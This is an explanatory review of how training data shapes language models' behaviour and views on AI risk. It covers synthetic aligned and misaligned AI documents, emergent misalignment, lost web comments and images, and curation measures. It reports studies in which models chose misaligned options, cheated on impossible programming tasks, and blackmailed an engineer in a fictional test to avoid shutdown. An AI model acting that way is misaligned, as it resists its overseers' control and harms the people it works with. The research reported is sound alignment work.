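To turn the models into chatbots, Tice and colleagues gave them all the same further training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also tested models that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions. For models tested after further training, the prompt did not describe the assistant.

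| Synthetic documents | When added | Before further training | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered text | – | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| None, filtered text | – | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Misaligned AI | After midtraining | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
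| Aligned AI | After midtraining | 0.9 | 15.2 |

The effect of the documents about aligned AI shrank but did not disappear. The benefit of filtering fell from about 14 points to 4, but it was still 10 points when the prompt began "You are an AI assistant".

Surprisingly, the model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AI ended 8 points below the unfiltered model. It was also lower on the textbook questions and with every prompt the team tried. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that sees bad behaviour early may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress. If so, that would be a reason to keep such text in the training data.

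However, the comparison is imperfect because the unfiltered model started from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) made for an earlier project, while the team trained the other model from the beginning, with the documents in a different order. The team trained each model only once, and the published error margins reflect changes in prompt wording, so they do not show how much a second training run would differ. The team also could not explain why the model with the misaligned documents made misaligned choices at a sharply lower rate early in midtraining, when the proportion of documents about misaligned AI had not changed.

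The models that received the documents late allow a cleaner comparison because they started from the same checkpoint as the unfiltered model. After further training, they chose the misaligned option about 10 percentage points more often than the unfiltered model did. This is the experiment's best evidence that training on text about misaligned AI can make a finished chatbot's choices worse. However, the documents were concentrated near the end of training, whereas such stories are scattered through an ordinary web corpus.

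Pretraining a model to expect good behavior from AI did not protect it from bad training later. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four models showed this effect, and none was consistently more resistant. Harmless training on programming and multiple-choice questions left the differences between the models mostly intact.

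The documents about aligned AI may also make the model less capable. Adding them throughout training lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 4 points, which Tice and colleagues describe as minor. But on PIQA, where each question has two options, accuracy fell from 66% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell to 54% for the model trained on documents about misaligned AI, so the aligned behaviour itself probably didn't cause the drop.

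### How much the questions can show

A strong model can easily tell which option is misaligned. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. A low score therefore means that a model predicts the good option for an AI. It doesn't show what the model would do over a long task with access to email and a company's files. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their models were too weak to be tested on such tasks.

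The synthetic documents were also very similar to the article questions. The textbook questions are a useful check, but the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar risks. In the aligned answers, the AI typically reports a problem to humans or accepts their oversight, so a model could do well on both sets by learning that pattern.

Another experiment by Tice and colleagues supports this concern. During midtraining, they added ordinary fiction with good AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than the scenario documents used at that stage, even though it had more tokens (881 million versus 500 million). The team says the main reason may be that the scenario documents resemble the test. They also point out that most of a novel is plot and scenery, so the fiction contained less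 text about how an AI should behave.

Other models reached similar scores without these documents. OLMo 3 7B, a model of about the same size from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the best model that Tice and colleagues trained on unfiltered text. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the older OLMo 2 7B chose it 7.7% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the same Tice model. The OLMo models had more training of other kinds, which suggests that part of the documents' benefit could disappear in a model with a more thorough training process, though the comparison doesn't show that the documents are useless.

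### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI tested this with the same documents and a stronger model. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, one on as many about misaligned AI, and one on neither. OpenAI then trained all three further on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

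On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences and far fewer misaligned choices overall. This order did not hold on other tests. In conversations, the two models with added documents usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the model without them. On one test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the model with documents about misaligned AI did better than the one with documents about aligned AI. When the models worked as agents, for example on impossible programming tasks that encouraged cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

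OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaves. This would fit Tice and colleagues' surprising result. OpenAI may also have trained on too little of this text, since it used about 340 million tokens and added them only after pretraining.

Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when the model had tools in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

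The researchers then trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

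This is stronger evidence than a score on questions that match the documents, because the test was so different from the training text. It also suggests that fiction can work, although it had little effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment. The Anthropic stories narrated the character's reasons and inner state, and the researchers combined them with direct descriptions of Claude. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features matter, and say that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have the same effect.

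The two companies' results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's model trained on documents about aligned AI did clearly better than the one trained on documents about misaligned AI on only a few tests, and blackmail was one of them. Anthropic's documents also described the particular assistant the model was to become, while OpenAI's described many fictional AIs.

Neither company removed the original science fiction and safety research from pretraining, so Anthropic's explanation that the model learned its bad expectations from such text is plausible but untested. New documents can improve a model's behaviour even if the old ones didn't cause the problem.

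### Early documents and later training

Tice and colleagues concluded that developers can add documents about aligned AI late in training and still get most of the benefit. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a different kind of text: short first-person reflections inserted into about 10% of pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, and each responded to the text before it in light of a written constitution. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless.

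The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas involving AI that the reflections had not targeted. Models with reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option less often, but models given the same reflections only at the end did not improve. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training, and 19 points for one with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Late reflections did make models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

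The difference in documents could explain the disagreement. Tice and colleagues' documents resembled the test questions, and a model may learn a specific pattern like that quickly at any stage of training. A general habit of judging what it reads may take longer to learn. This is a guess, because the two teams also used different tests and different further training.

The reflections resemble readers' comments, because each is a short response attached to someone else's text. They added only 0.55% to the training text yet changed the models' choices, which makes it more plausible that comments under web pages could matter too. But every reflection followed the same constitution and came after a special marker that also introduced the assistant's answers in later training. Real comments disagree with one another and have no such link to the assistant. Minder and colleagues also found that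 the reflections helped less when the later training conversations did not match them in style and values.

Later training can also cancel the effect of documents almost completely. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used a fictional task in which a model chooses a ship for a trading run. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. The team then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

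The researchers then repeated the practice stage after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The documents had determined the model's choice when the examples left it open, but a few clear examples had more influence than the documents.

Baines and colleagues also tested two rules that appeared in the documents but not in the practice examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents therefore had some effect where examples were missing, which is the situation that matters most because developers can't demonstrate the right behaviour for every case. But the effect was unreliable, and it weakened when the team replaced documents showing dispatchers following the two rules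 with general descriptions of the rules.

A fictional shipping company is very different from a debate about AI, and the team's training process was simpler than a large company's. Even so, the result makes it risky to infer a finished model's behaviour from its pretraining text, because a small set of examples added near the end of training may determine that behaviour.

### Behaviour and beliefs

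All these experiments concern what a model does when it plays an AI, not what it believes about the risks of AI. To answer one of Tice and colleagues' questions well, a model has to predict that an AI assistant would let its developers shut it down, but it doesn't need to know how likely experts think a catastrophe is, what evidence they rely on or how critics have replied.

A model's statements can also differ from its behavior. In the shipping experiment, one model followed the charter 90% of the time and another followed it 13% of the time, but both endorsed it about equally in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that after training on the constitution documents, a model gave different answers to questions about what Claude thinks and questions about what the model itself thinks.

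A change to the training data that improves a model's behaviour could make its beliefs less accurate. Tice and colleagues generated about 7.5 million documents in which an AI faces a temptation and does the right thing. A model trained on them might infer that real AI systems nearly always behave well, and reassure a user who asks whether they are dangerous. The filtered model might make good choices in the test but give poor advice on AI policy, because the blocklist had removed most of the debate. Neither problem would change the percentages in the tables.

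## Does the loss distort what models learn about AI risk?

The argument that missing comments and images distort what models learn about AI risk depends on four claims, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Conversion to text removes some kinds of content more than others | Strong, though pipelines differ in what they remove |
| On AI risk, the removed content takes different positions or gives different reasons | Weak for comments on AI, better for comments on climate change, almost none for images |
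| Changing the mixture of training text changes the model | Strong for small models, but with text far more one-sided than real comments |
| The change survives later training | Mixed |

The argument depends on all four. A direct test would train one model on web pages with their comments and another on the same pages without them, then ask both about AI risk. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Present evidence suggests a distortion is possible, but it is hard to predict even whether it would lead models to express more or less concern about AI.

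### How removing comments changes a mixture

Suppose that an article about AI risk has 3,000 tokens, 20% of them in passages that doubt the danger. The comments below it have 6,000 tokens, and 50% of those are sceptical in the same sense. (All these numbers are illustrative.) With the comments, the sceptical share of the page is

(3,000 × 0.2 + 6,000 × 0.5) / 9,000 = 40%

and without them it is 20%. In general, if the article has *a* tokens with a sceptical share *s*, and the comments have *c* tokens with a sceptical share *t*, the share for the whole page is

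(*a* × *s* + *c* × *t*) / (*a* + *c*)

Deleting the comments lowers this share by

*c* × (*t* − *s*) / (*a* + *c*)

Removing comments that are less sceptical than the article makes the page more sceptical on average. If the comments are exactly as sceptical as the article, removing them doesn't change the average, however many there are.

| Sceptical share of article | Sceptical share of comments | Page with comments | Page without comments |
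|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Most web pages have no comments, and extractors keep some of those that exist, so the distortion is probably smaller than a fall from 40% to 20%. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether propaganda posted in comment sections could reach a training corpus, and found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl. When they added test comments to stored copies of such pages and ran the extractor Resiliparse, it kept 71.9% of the test comments. DCLM's developers used the same extractor, so DCLM probably contains many readers' comments, although a different version or setting could change the result.

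Based on these figures, the effect on a whole corpus is much smaller. If 3.4% of pages had 6,000 tokens of comments and the rest had none, the average page would have 3,000 tokens of article and 204 of comments. The sceptical share would be 21.9% with all the comments, 21.4% with only those that Resiliparse keeps, and 20% with none.

The average probably understates the effect on what models learn about AI risk. Graf and colleagues searched for signs of known comment systems, and 85% of the pages they found ran on WordPress. They may have missed forums with their own software, such as LessWrong, where people have argued about AI risk for years. For a site where nearly every post has a long discussion, the single-page calculation is a better guide than the average.

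Filters then removed most of the pages with comments. Only 5.5% of those whose test comment had survived extraction passed the filters of Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and 7.2% passed with their original comments in place. The filters discard an article together with its comments, and the language filter alone removed about 60% of the pages that reached it. Graf and colleagues give no survival rate for pages without comments, so these figures don't show that the filters disfavour discussion. Wettig and colleagues found that other filters differ in their effect on discussion. FineWeb-Edu's classifier roughly halves the share of comment sections, while DCLM's raises it.

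### Articles and comments about AI

The largest comparison of AI coverage with readers' comments comes from South Korea. In *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) collected 56,468 articles that mentioned generative AI and were published on the news portal Naver between January 2023 and June 2024. For each article, they took up to ten comments, ranked by likes minus dislikes. They used software to group article sentences and comments by topic.

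The six largest topics in the articles all concerned technology, business and investment, including company announcements, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and share prices. Negative themes dominated the comments. This suggests that a corpus without comments would give a more commercial picture of AI.

Kim and Jung's study is weaker evidence about AI risk. The six article topics cover only 11.6% of the sentences, so most of the coverage was about something else. Their examples of negative themes in the comments are gaming regulation, cryptocurrency losses and fake news, and two of these have little to do with AI. Readers may have been using AI stories to complain about other things. Grouping comments by topic also doesn't show whether a comment agrees with the article above it.

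A much smaller analysis does address AI risk. The LessWrong user gabrielrecc had the model Claude Fable sort 199 comments on a *New York Times* guest essay by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who had warned of the danger. Each comment had at least two upvotes and was placed in one category. In four of the categories, commenters doubted the essay's alarm, arguing that AI is not really an agent, that companies use fear as marketing, that the essay does not justify its step to extinction, or that the threat is overblown. These four categories held 32 of the comments (16%) and 10% of the upvotes.

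Readers differed from Soares more in their reasons than in their conclusion. Commenters in the category with the most upvotes argued that greed would keep the race going whatever anyone said. Those in two other categories blamed wealthy technology owners or demanded criminal penalties and strict liability. These three categories contain only 31 comments but received a quarter of all upvotes. An extractor that deleted the comments would keep Soares's warning but lose much of what readers thought was causing the danger.

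gabrielrecc earlier analysed comments on the newspaper's coverage of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The most upvoted theme was alarm about human survival, although the article was not explicitly about that. So deleting comments would remove alarm from the news coverage and some scepticism from the essay. Across many articles, such effects could partly cancel out.

A model sorted these samples, which all come from readers of one newspaper. Another LessWrong user replied that the two main sceptical views, that AI is not an agent and that the alarm is marketing, seemed to be the most common on YouTube, Reddit and Hacker News. A third suspected that people who comment on such sites are less typical of the public than the mainstream media are. Neither offered data, but the disagreement is a good reason not to assume that comments all take one position.

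Kim and Jung cite a study of 501 popular YouTube videos about AI, which found that videos emphasising a threat to society were more likely to attract views and comments. If web pages follow the same pattern, deleting comments would remove more text from alarming pages than from others. Whether this makes the remaining text more or less alarming overall depends on whether the commenters agree with the pages.

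### Climate change as a comparison

Researchers have studied comments on climate change more closely. For *Public Spheres of Skepticism* (Kaiser, 2017), five coders read 10,262 comments from four German news sites and six climate blogs, posted around the publication of three United Nations climate reports in 2013 and 2014. Of the 4,425 on-topic comments, 42.8% expressed doubt about climate change or climate science. An earlier study that Kaiser cites found sceptical arguments in only 7% of German news coverage of a 2011 climate conference.

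Sceptics ran two of the six blogs, which could have inflated the overall sceptical share. But leaving out the blogs and weighting the four news sites by their number of relevant comments raises that share to about 48%.

| News site | Relevant comments | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| *Welt* (conservative) | 508 | 76.8% |
| *Bild* (conservative) | 244 | 74.6% |
| *Spiegel* (liberal) | 1,173 | 41.8% |
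| *Zeit* (liberal) | 755 | 31.4% |

This is the best evidence that comments can differ sharply from the articles above them. It also shows that the difference varies by site, so a corpus could shift if an extractor recognised the comment section of *Welt* but not that of *Zeit*.

Comment sections also contain rebuttals. Of 1,377 direct replies to sceptical comments, 37% corrected the commenter, often in detail, another 27% were critical or mocking, and only 22% agreed. An extractor that deletes comment sections removes these rebuttals along with the sceptical comments.

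*Discussing climate change online* (Lörcher and Taddicken, 2017), a second German study, reached a milder conclusion. It compared articles from *Spiegel* and *Welt* with the comments under them, around the time of the first of the same three reports. Scepticism appeared almost only in the comments, and it was rare even there. On a scale from −1 (denial) to 1 (conviction), comments that addressed whether the climate is changing averaged 0.6, compared with 0.9 for articles.

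The two studies disagree largely because they define scepticism differently. Kaiser counted any doubt about climate science, such as claims that it is uncertain, politicised or exaggerated, and these doubts made up 46% of the sceptical arguments. Lörcher and Taddicken measured doubts about science separately and also found a wide gap there, with the credibility of climate science averaging −0.2 in comments and 1.0 in articles. But only about five articles discussed credibility, so the average for articles is unreliable.

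Anyone who measures scepticism about AI risk will face the same choice. "AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors" expresses doubt about the people giving the warning, and a coder could either count it as scepticism about the risk or not. That decision could change *t* in the formula from well above *s* to about equal to *s*.

*Echo Chambers of Denial* (2018) compared comments on climate news in the United States, Britain, Germany, India and Switzerland, and found that users tended to adapt to the dominant opinion of the outlet. Where that happens, deleting comments does not change the balance of opinion much. However, denial was more visible in comment sections in countries where public debate reflected the scientific consensus. That fits the German results and suggests that the gap between articles and comments is widest where the articles agree with one another.

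AI coverage is less uniform than that. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) estimates that North American articles about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative in tone, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in other regions. North American articles on other subjects were also more negative, so much of this difference reflects how the region's journalists write in general. Keeping only English text presumably raises the North American share of the news in a corpus, which could affect the tone of its AI coverage more than deleting comments does.

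### Pictures in AI coverage

These comparisons of articles and comments used only text, so the case that images change the balance rests on reasoning alone. The formula also has no obvious place for an image. A picture of a robot with glowing eyes above a story about office software adds menace that the text may lack, and a text corpus loses it. A chart of incidents might support or undermine the author's warning.

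Losing pictures of robots probably makes AI coverage less dramatic, while losing charts and screenshots could affect both sides of the debate. A person who warns about AI may post a screenshot of a model threatening a user, and a sceptic may reply with a screenshot of the full conversation. The extracted text would then contain both claims without the evidence for them. How often this happens in writing about AI is unknown.

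### A rebuttal as a comment or as a post

The responses to one essay show why it matters where an objection is published. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of advanced AI, published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on LessWrong. He argued in more than forty numbered points that such AI would probably kill everyone. Readers left hundreds of comments, many disputing particular points.

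Two weeks later Paul Christiano, another leading AI safety researcher, published "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" as a separate post. Christiano accepted that AI systems might permanently take power from humanity. But he argued, among other things, that Yudkowsky had blurred the claim that people must succeed on the first critical attempt with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures.

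To an extractor, Christiano's post is the main content of its own page. The objections under Yudkowsky's post are part of a comment section. Suppose that any page passes the filters with probability *p* and that the extractor keeps a comment with probability *k*. If the two are independent, then

- a rebuttal published as a post survives with probability *p*;
- a rebuttal left as a comment survives with probability *p* × *k*.

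With comments switched off, *k* is close to zero. At the rate Graf and colleagues measured for Resiliparse, *k* is about 0.72 and the disadvantage is modest. This is what the usual rules would do to these two pages, which may differ from what happened to them in a particular corpus.

A reply published as a separate post is also more useful to a model after extraction. Christiano names the person and the essay he is answering and states each disputed claim before rejecting it. A comment that begins "I don't buy number 6" can't be understood without the original list. But a surviving comment is in the same document as the post, so a model can learn the claim and the objection together. Christiano's post may be in a different part of the corpus from Yudkowsky's, or be there without it.

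Few readers with one good objection write a whole post about it. People with a reputation, time and an audience are more likely to. A corpus without comments would therefore still contain disagreement about AI risk, but mostly between established writers. It would lose short corrections, questions that expose an unclear step in an argument, and the author's concessions. Readers' replies to Christiano could be lost too, because they are in the comments under his post.

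### From training text to a model's preferences

Even a large change in the mixture matters only if it changes the model. Tice and colleagues' experiment gives causal evidence about behaviour, and Graf and colleagues tested something closer to an opinion. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text plus a small amount of text that favoured one of two rival companies. The added text was short questions and answers like those someone might post in a comment section. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements that favoured the chosen company. The table shows the results for the largest model.

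| Added text, as a share of training tokens | Before further training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

One token in 100,000 was enough to move the model by 11 percentage points before further training. A small body of comments can therefore affect a model's preferences, at least under these conditions.

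But the conditions strongly favoured an effect. All the added text for a pair of companies took the same side and came from only 40 short passages, so the model must have been trained on each passage hundreds of times. A real comment section contains many different arguments, and readers contradict one another. A preference between two brand names is also much simpler than a view about AI risk, which involves a probability, several possible causes and judgements about evidence.

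Ceron and colleagues' audit of political opinions covers more realistic text but shows only correlation. None of its eight policy issues concerns AI, and each correlation between a corpus and a model is based on only eight points, one per issue. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.96. The lowest, for the Pythia model and The Pile, was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. These results make it no more than plausible that models absorb the balance of opinion in their training text.

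### Models' own estimates of AI risk

Models from different developers mostly agree about AI risk. If different losses had produced very different beliefs, we might expect the models to disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The wording matched a question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

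| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models' average lies between the researchers' median and their mean, so there is no clear sign that models overestimate or underestimate the risk. But the models' answers vary less. Almost no model gives an answer near zero, as many researchers do, or above 50%. A person who asked several chatbots might conclude that experts agree on about 10%.

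This has a simpler explanation than missing dissent in the training data. A model that has learned the whole range of human opinion may still answer with a typical value, and many such models would give similar answers. Kauk would have needed to ask the models how widely researchers' estimates vary to find out whether they had lost knowledge of the disagreement. The models could also be repeating published surveys. About 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo training data and alignment choices.

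Other patterns fit this explanation. Reasoning for longer barely changed the models' estimates, though it raised the upper end of the range they considered plausible. Newer models gave estimates that were closer together but not higher on average. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, did give higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. This trend would be harder to explain if the estimates came only from a fixed set of published numbers. But expensive models may differ in their data and alignment as well as in capability.

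The causes the models chose may be a better clue than the probability. Kauk offered four causes, and the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers. They chose competitive pressure, which was defined to include companies that put profits before safety, in only 10%. By contrast, greed and wealthy owners were prominent in the comments on Soares's essay. We would expect this difference if models had learned about AI risk mainly from the safety literature and little from readers' comments. This is weak evidence, because the *Times* readers were answering an essay, not choosing among four definitions, and because safety researchers may be right about the most likely cause.

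### What later training leaves

In Graf and colleagues' experiment, further training on ordinary chat and safety examples removed most of the effect. The companies did not appear in the added form in these examples. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, but models with at least 709 million parameters kept less than 15% at the highest dose. If this trend continued, the preference would almost vanish in a large commercial model, but that is a long extrapolation because the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters.

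Tice and colleagues found more persistence in larger models, but their results don't support a simple rule. The benefit of documents about well-behaved AI survived further training, yet the model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Both experiments used relatively light further training, and neither tracked beliefs about AI risk.

Opinions can also persist because later training supplies them again. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's political positions leaned the same way at every stage of training. Political documents made up about 2.5% of its later training data, compared with an average of 5.4% in the pretraining corpora, but they were more one-sided. The first set of training conversations had 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 in the main pretraining corpus. Those conversations may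 have shaped the final model's positions as much as the web did.

Developers can train a model on examples that describe expert disagreement about AI risk without taking sides. The model's answers may then look balanced whether or not its training text included the comments. The missing comments could still matter when a user asks for the best objection to a particular argument, because training a model to be balanced does not teach it that objection.

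### Whether comments would improve the balance

A corpus with every comment would not be a neutral standard, because the people who comment are a small and unusual group. Kaiser cites a survey in which about 10% of Germans doubted climate change, far below the share of comments that were sceptical. On that subject, deleting the comments would bring a corpus closer to both public opinion and the science.

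The same reasoning is harder to apply to AI risk. Climate scientists broadly agree that human activity is changing the climate, so a curator has good grounds for calling many sceptical comments mistaken. In the survey that Kauk used, AI researchers' estimates of the risk ranged from 0% to 100%. Without an accepted answer, a curator can't tell whether a shift in either direction makes the corpus more accurate.

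Comments can still be abusive or wrong about simple facts. Kim and Jung note that the Korean comments often included profanity, and they discarded those of three words or fewer because most were too ambiguous to interpret. A model gains little from reading "we're doomed" repeatedly. If kept, such remarks could drown out the careful arguments on both sides, since training weights the tokens in an insult and a concession equally.

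Images raise a similar problem. If the most common image in AI coverage is a menacing robot, a text-only corpus may describe AI less sensationally than what people see online. Restoring every image might add more sensationalism than evidence about AI risk.

A model can also learn general arguments about AI risk, such as commercial pressure or the motives of AI companies, from essays and research papers. Those sources are less likely to include a reader's correction to a particular article, such as a comment that the number of agents had grown faster than the number of incidents. Journalists and researchers rarely write a second article to repeat a correction like that.

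## What curators can keep, and how to test whether it matters

A developer can keep corrections like these at several points between the crawl and the finished corpus. The measures that take the fewest resources preserve what people posted, while those that take the most have a language model write a substitute, which introduces the model's own errors and opinions.

| Measure | What it restores | Main cost | Main risk |
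|---|---|---|---|
| Save the raw page and its images | Nothing at first, but it allows later extraction | Storage | Keeping posts that their authors later delete |
| Choose the extractor by page type | Forum posts, tables, code | A page classifier and a second extractor | Wrongly classified pages |
| Keep captions and alt text | Names and some of what an image showed | Almost nothing | File names and stock phrases |
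| Describe images with a model | The general content of a picture | GPU time | Invented or missing details |
| Keep replies with their post | Rebuttals, corrections, concessions | Longer documents, more filtering | Spam, abuse, personal information |
| Record what the pipeline removed | Nothing, but it shows where losses occur | Small during extraction, large afterwards | Trusting unreliable labels |

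### Keeping the original material

Nearly every other measure depends on having the raw page. Common Crawl already stores the WARC files, so a developer who uses them only has to record where each document came from. A company with its own crawler has to pay for storage, and should save the images when it fetches the page, before the links break.

Li and colleagues found large differences between extractors on tables but not on general tests, and *WCXB* found large differences on forums. A developer could therefore keep the current extractor for articles and use another for forums and data tables. The program that sorts pages should use their HTML, because the extracted text may no longer show what kind of page it came from. Pooling the output of several extractors recovers whole pages but doesn't restore comments to a page that was kept without them.

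Keeping captions and alt text may require only a change of settings. Alt text is useful even if a model will also describe the image. *Semantic Caching for Improving Web Affordability* (2025) points out that alt text often identifies a particular person or object, while language models typically avoid doing so for privacy reasons. A model might write "a woman at a lectern" where the alt text gives her name.

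A developer could keep replies usable by putting a short line before each comment with its number, the number of the comment it answers and a neutral tag for its writer. This would add about ten tokens per comment and preserve most of what flattening removes. The Dolma experiment is a reason to keep such markup light, since artificial formatting may have hurt the models trained on whole threads.

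An extractor could also count the images and comments it deletes and save the totals with the document. Inferring the losses later takes more compute and is less reliable. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, labelling 23.6 billion documents in twelve categories, including missing content, took about 90,000 GPU-hours. Varshney and colleagues built a classifier that runs 50 times faster, but it reads only the first 512 tokens of a document, so it would usually miss comments at the end. Their results support keeping rejected documents, because models trained on filtered text from well below the usual quality threshold did better on programming tests than models trained on unfiltered text from the top tier.

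### Describing images with a model

Generated descriptions have become cheap. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports using about 12,700 GPU-hours to describe 490 million images, or 26 hours per million. *LAION-BVD* (2026) reports 12,200 hours on older GPUs for 300 million video frames, or 41 hours per million. *VILA²* (2024) reports a price of 12 cents per 1,000 images, compared with $36 for human labelling. At 12 cents per 1,000, describing the two billion images that Hugging Face downloaded would cost about $240,000.

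Accuracy is a bigger problem than price. Oh and colleagues had a language model split the first 64 words of each description into separate claims, for example about an object's colour. That model and one from another developer then checked each claim against the image. The models rejected 3% to 9% of the claims in the team's own descriptions, and 8% to 24% of those in four older collections.

One of the older collections comes from *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024), in which GPT-4V rated the generated captions 4.14 out of 5 for fluency and accuracy, and the original web captions 3.71. But the two models in the later audit rejected 18% and 22% of the claims in the generated captions. Some rejections were probably mistakes, since each model agreed with people on only about 85% of claims in a small check. Even so, captions with a high overall rating can contain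 many wrong details.

Charts are probably harder to describe than the photographs and illustrations that make up most of these collections. The two checking models disagreed most often about counts and about text inside images, which carry much of a chart's information. The audit also checks what a description states but not what it omits. The description "a line chart with a rising line" would pass the audit for the chart in the invented post about AI agents, even though it leaves out both numbers.

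The instructions given to a captioning model matter too. When Oh and colleagues changed only the instructions to their model, the average number of claims in the first 64 words of its captions rose from 11.3 to 15.2. They write that "every recaptioning policy injects bias".

Giving the model the surrounding page can make its descriptions more specific. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) describes a browser extension that does this for blind and partially sighted readers. For a training corpus, however, the page could also introduce errors into the descriptions. For example, the model may repeat an article's claim that incidents rose fivefold without detecting that the chart's axis is misleading.

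A cautious developer would have the model transcribe the words and numbers in charts and screenshots, skip most photographs, and mark every generated passage.

### Rewriting pages as dialogue

If a page's comments are gone, a model can rewrite the remaining text as a conversation. The best evidence that this can help comes from mathematics. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (*MIND*, 2024) used Llama 3 70B to rewrite mathematical web pages as conversations in seven styles. They continued training a seven-billion-parameter model on each version, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

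| Training text | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Original pages | 13.0 |
| Ordinary rephrasing | 11.7 |
| Two professors | 13.5 |
| Two students | 21.3 |
| Debate | 24.0 |
| Joint problem solving | 24.7 |

Akter and colleagues think the professors' conversations failed because each speaker assumed the other already understood the subject, so neither explained much. The gains in the other styles seem to come from the explanations the model added. Such explanations are useful in mathematics, where the model can often work out a missing step, but it can't work out which objection a particular reader posted under a blog post.

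The conversations also lost detail when the source text was long, so the team rewrote pages in 500-token pieces. On a page with a long discussion, splitting the text this way would often separate an objection from the claim it disputes.

More conversational text also helps with other tasks, but not as much. *BeyondWeb* (2025) estimates that conversation makes up less than 2.7% of web text, and reports that raising its share brings modest gains that diminish as more is added. It counts four kinds of page as conversational, including customer support and question-and-answer forums but not comment sections, so its results provide little evidence about arguments between readers.

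The compute needed to rewrite text depends mostly on the size of the model. *RePro* (2025) compares methods of rephrasing 72 billion tokens. They took between 698 GPU-hours, with a one-billion-parameter model, and 63,360, with a method based on a much larger model. *DocTalk* (2025) saves money by building dialogues from existing documents and generating only the user's questions, which also keeps more of the original wording. It estimates a cost of $23,750 for a corpus of eight billion tokens, nearly 70% less than generating everything.

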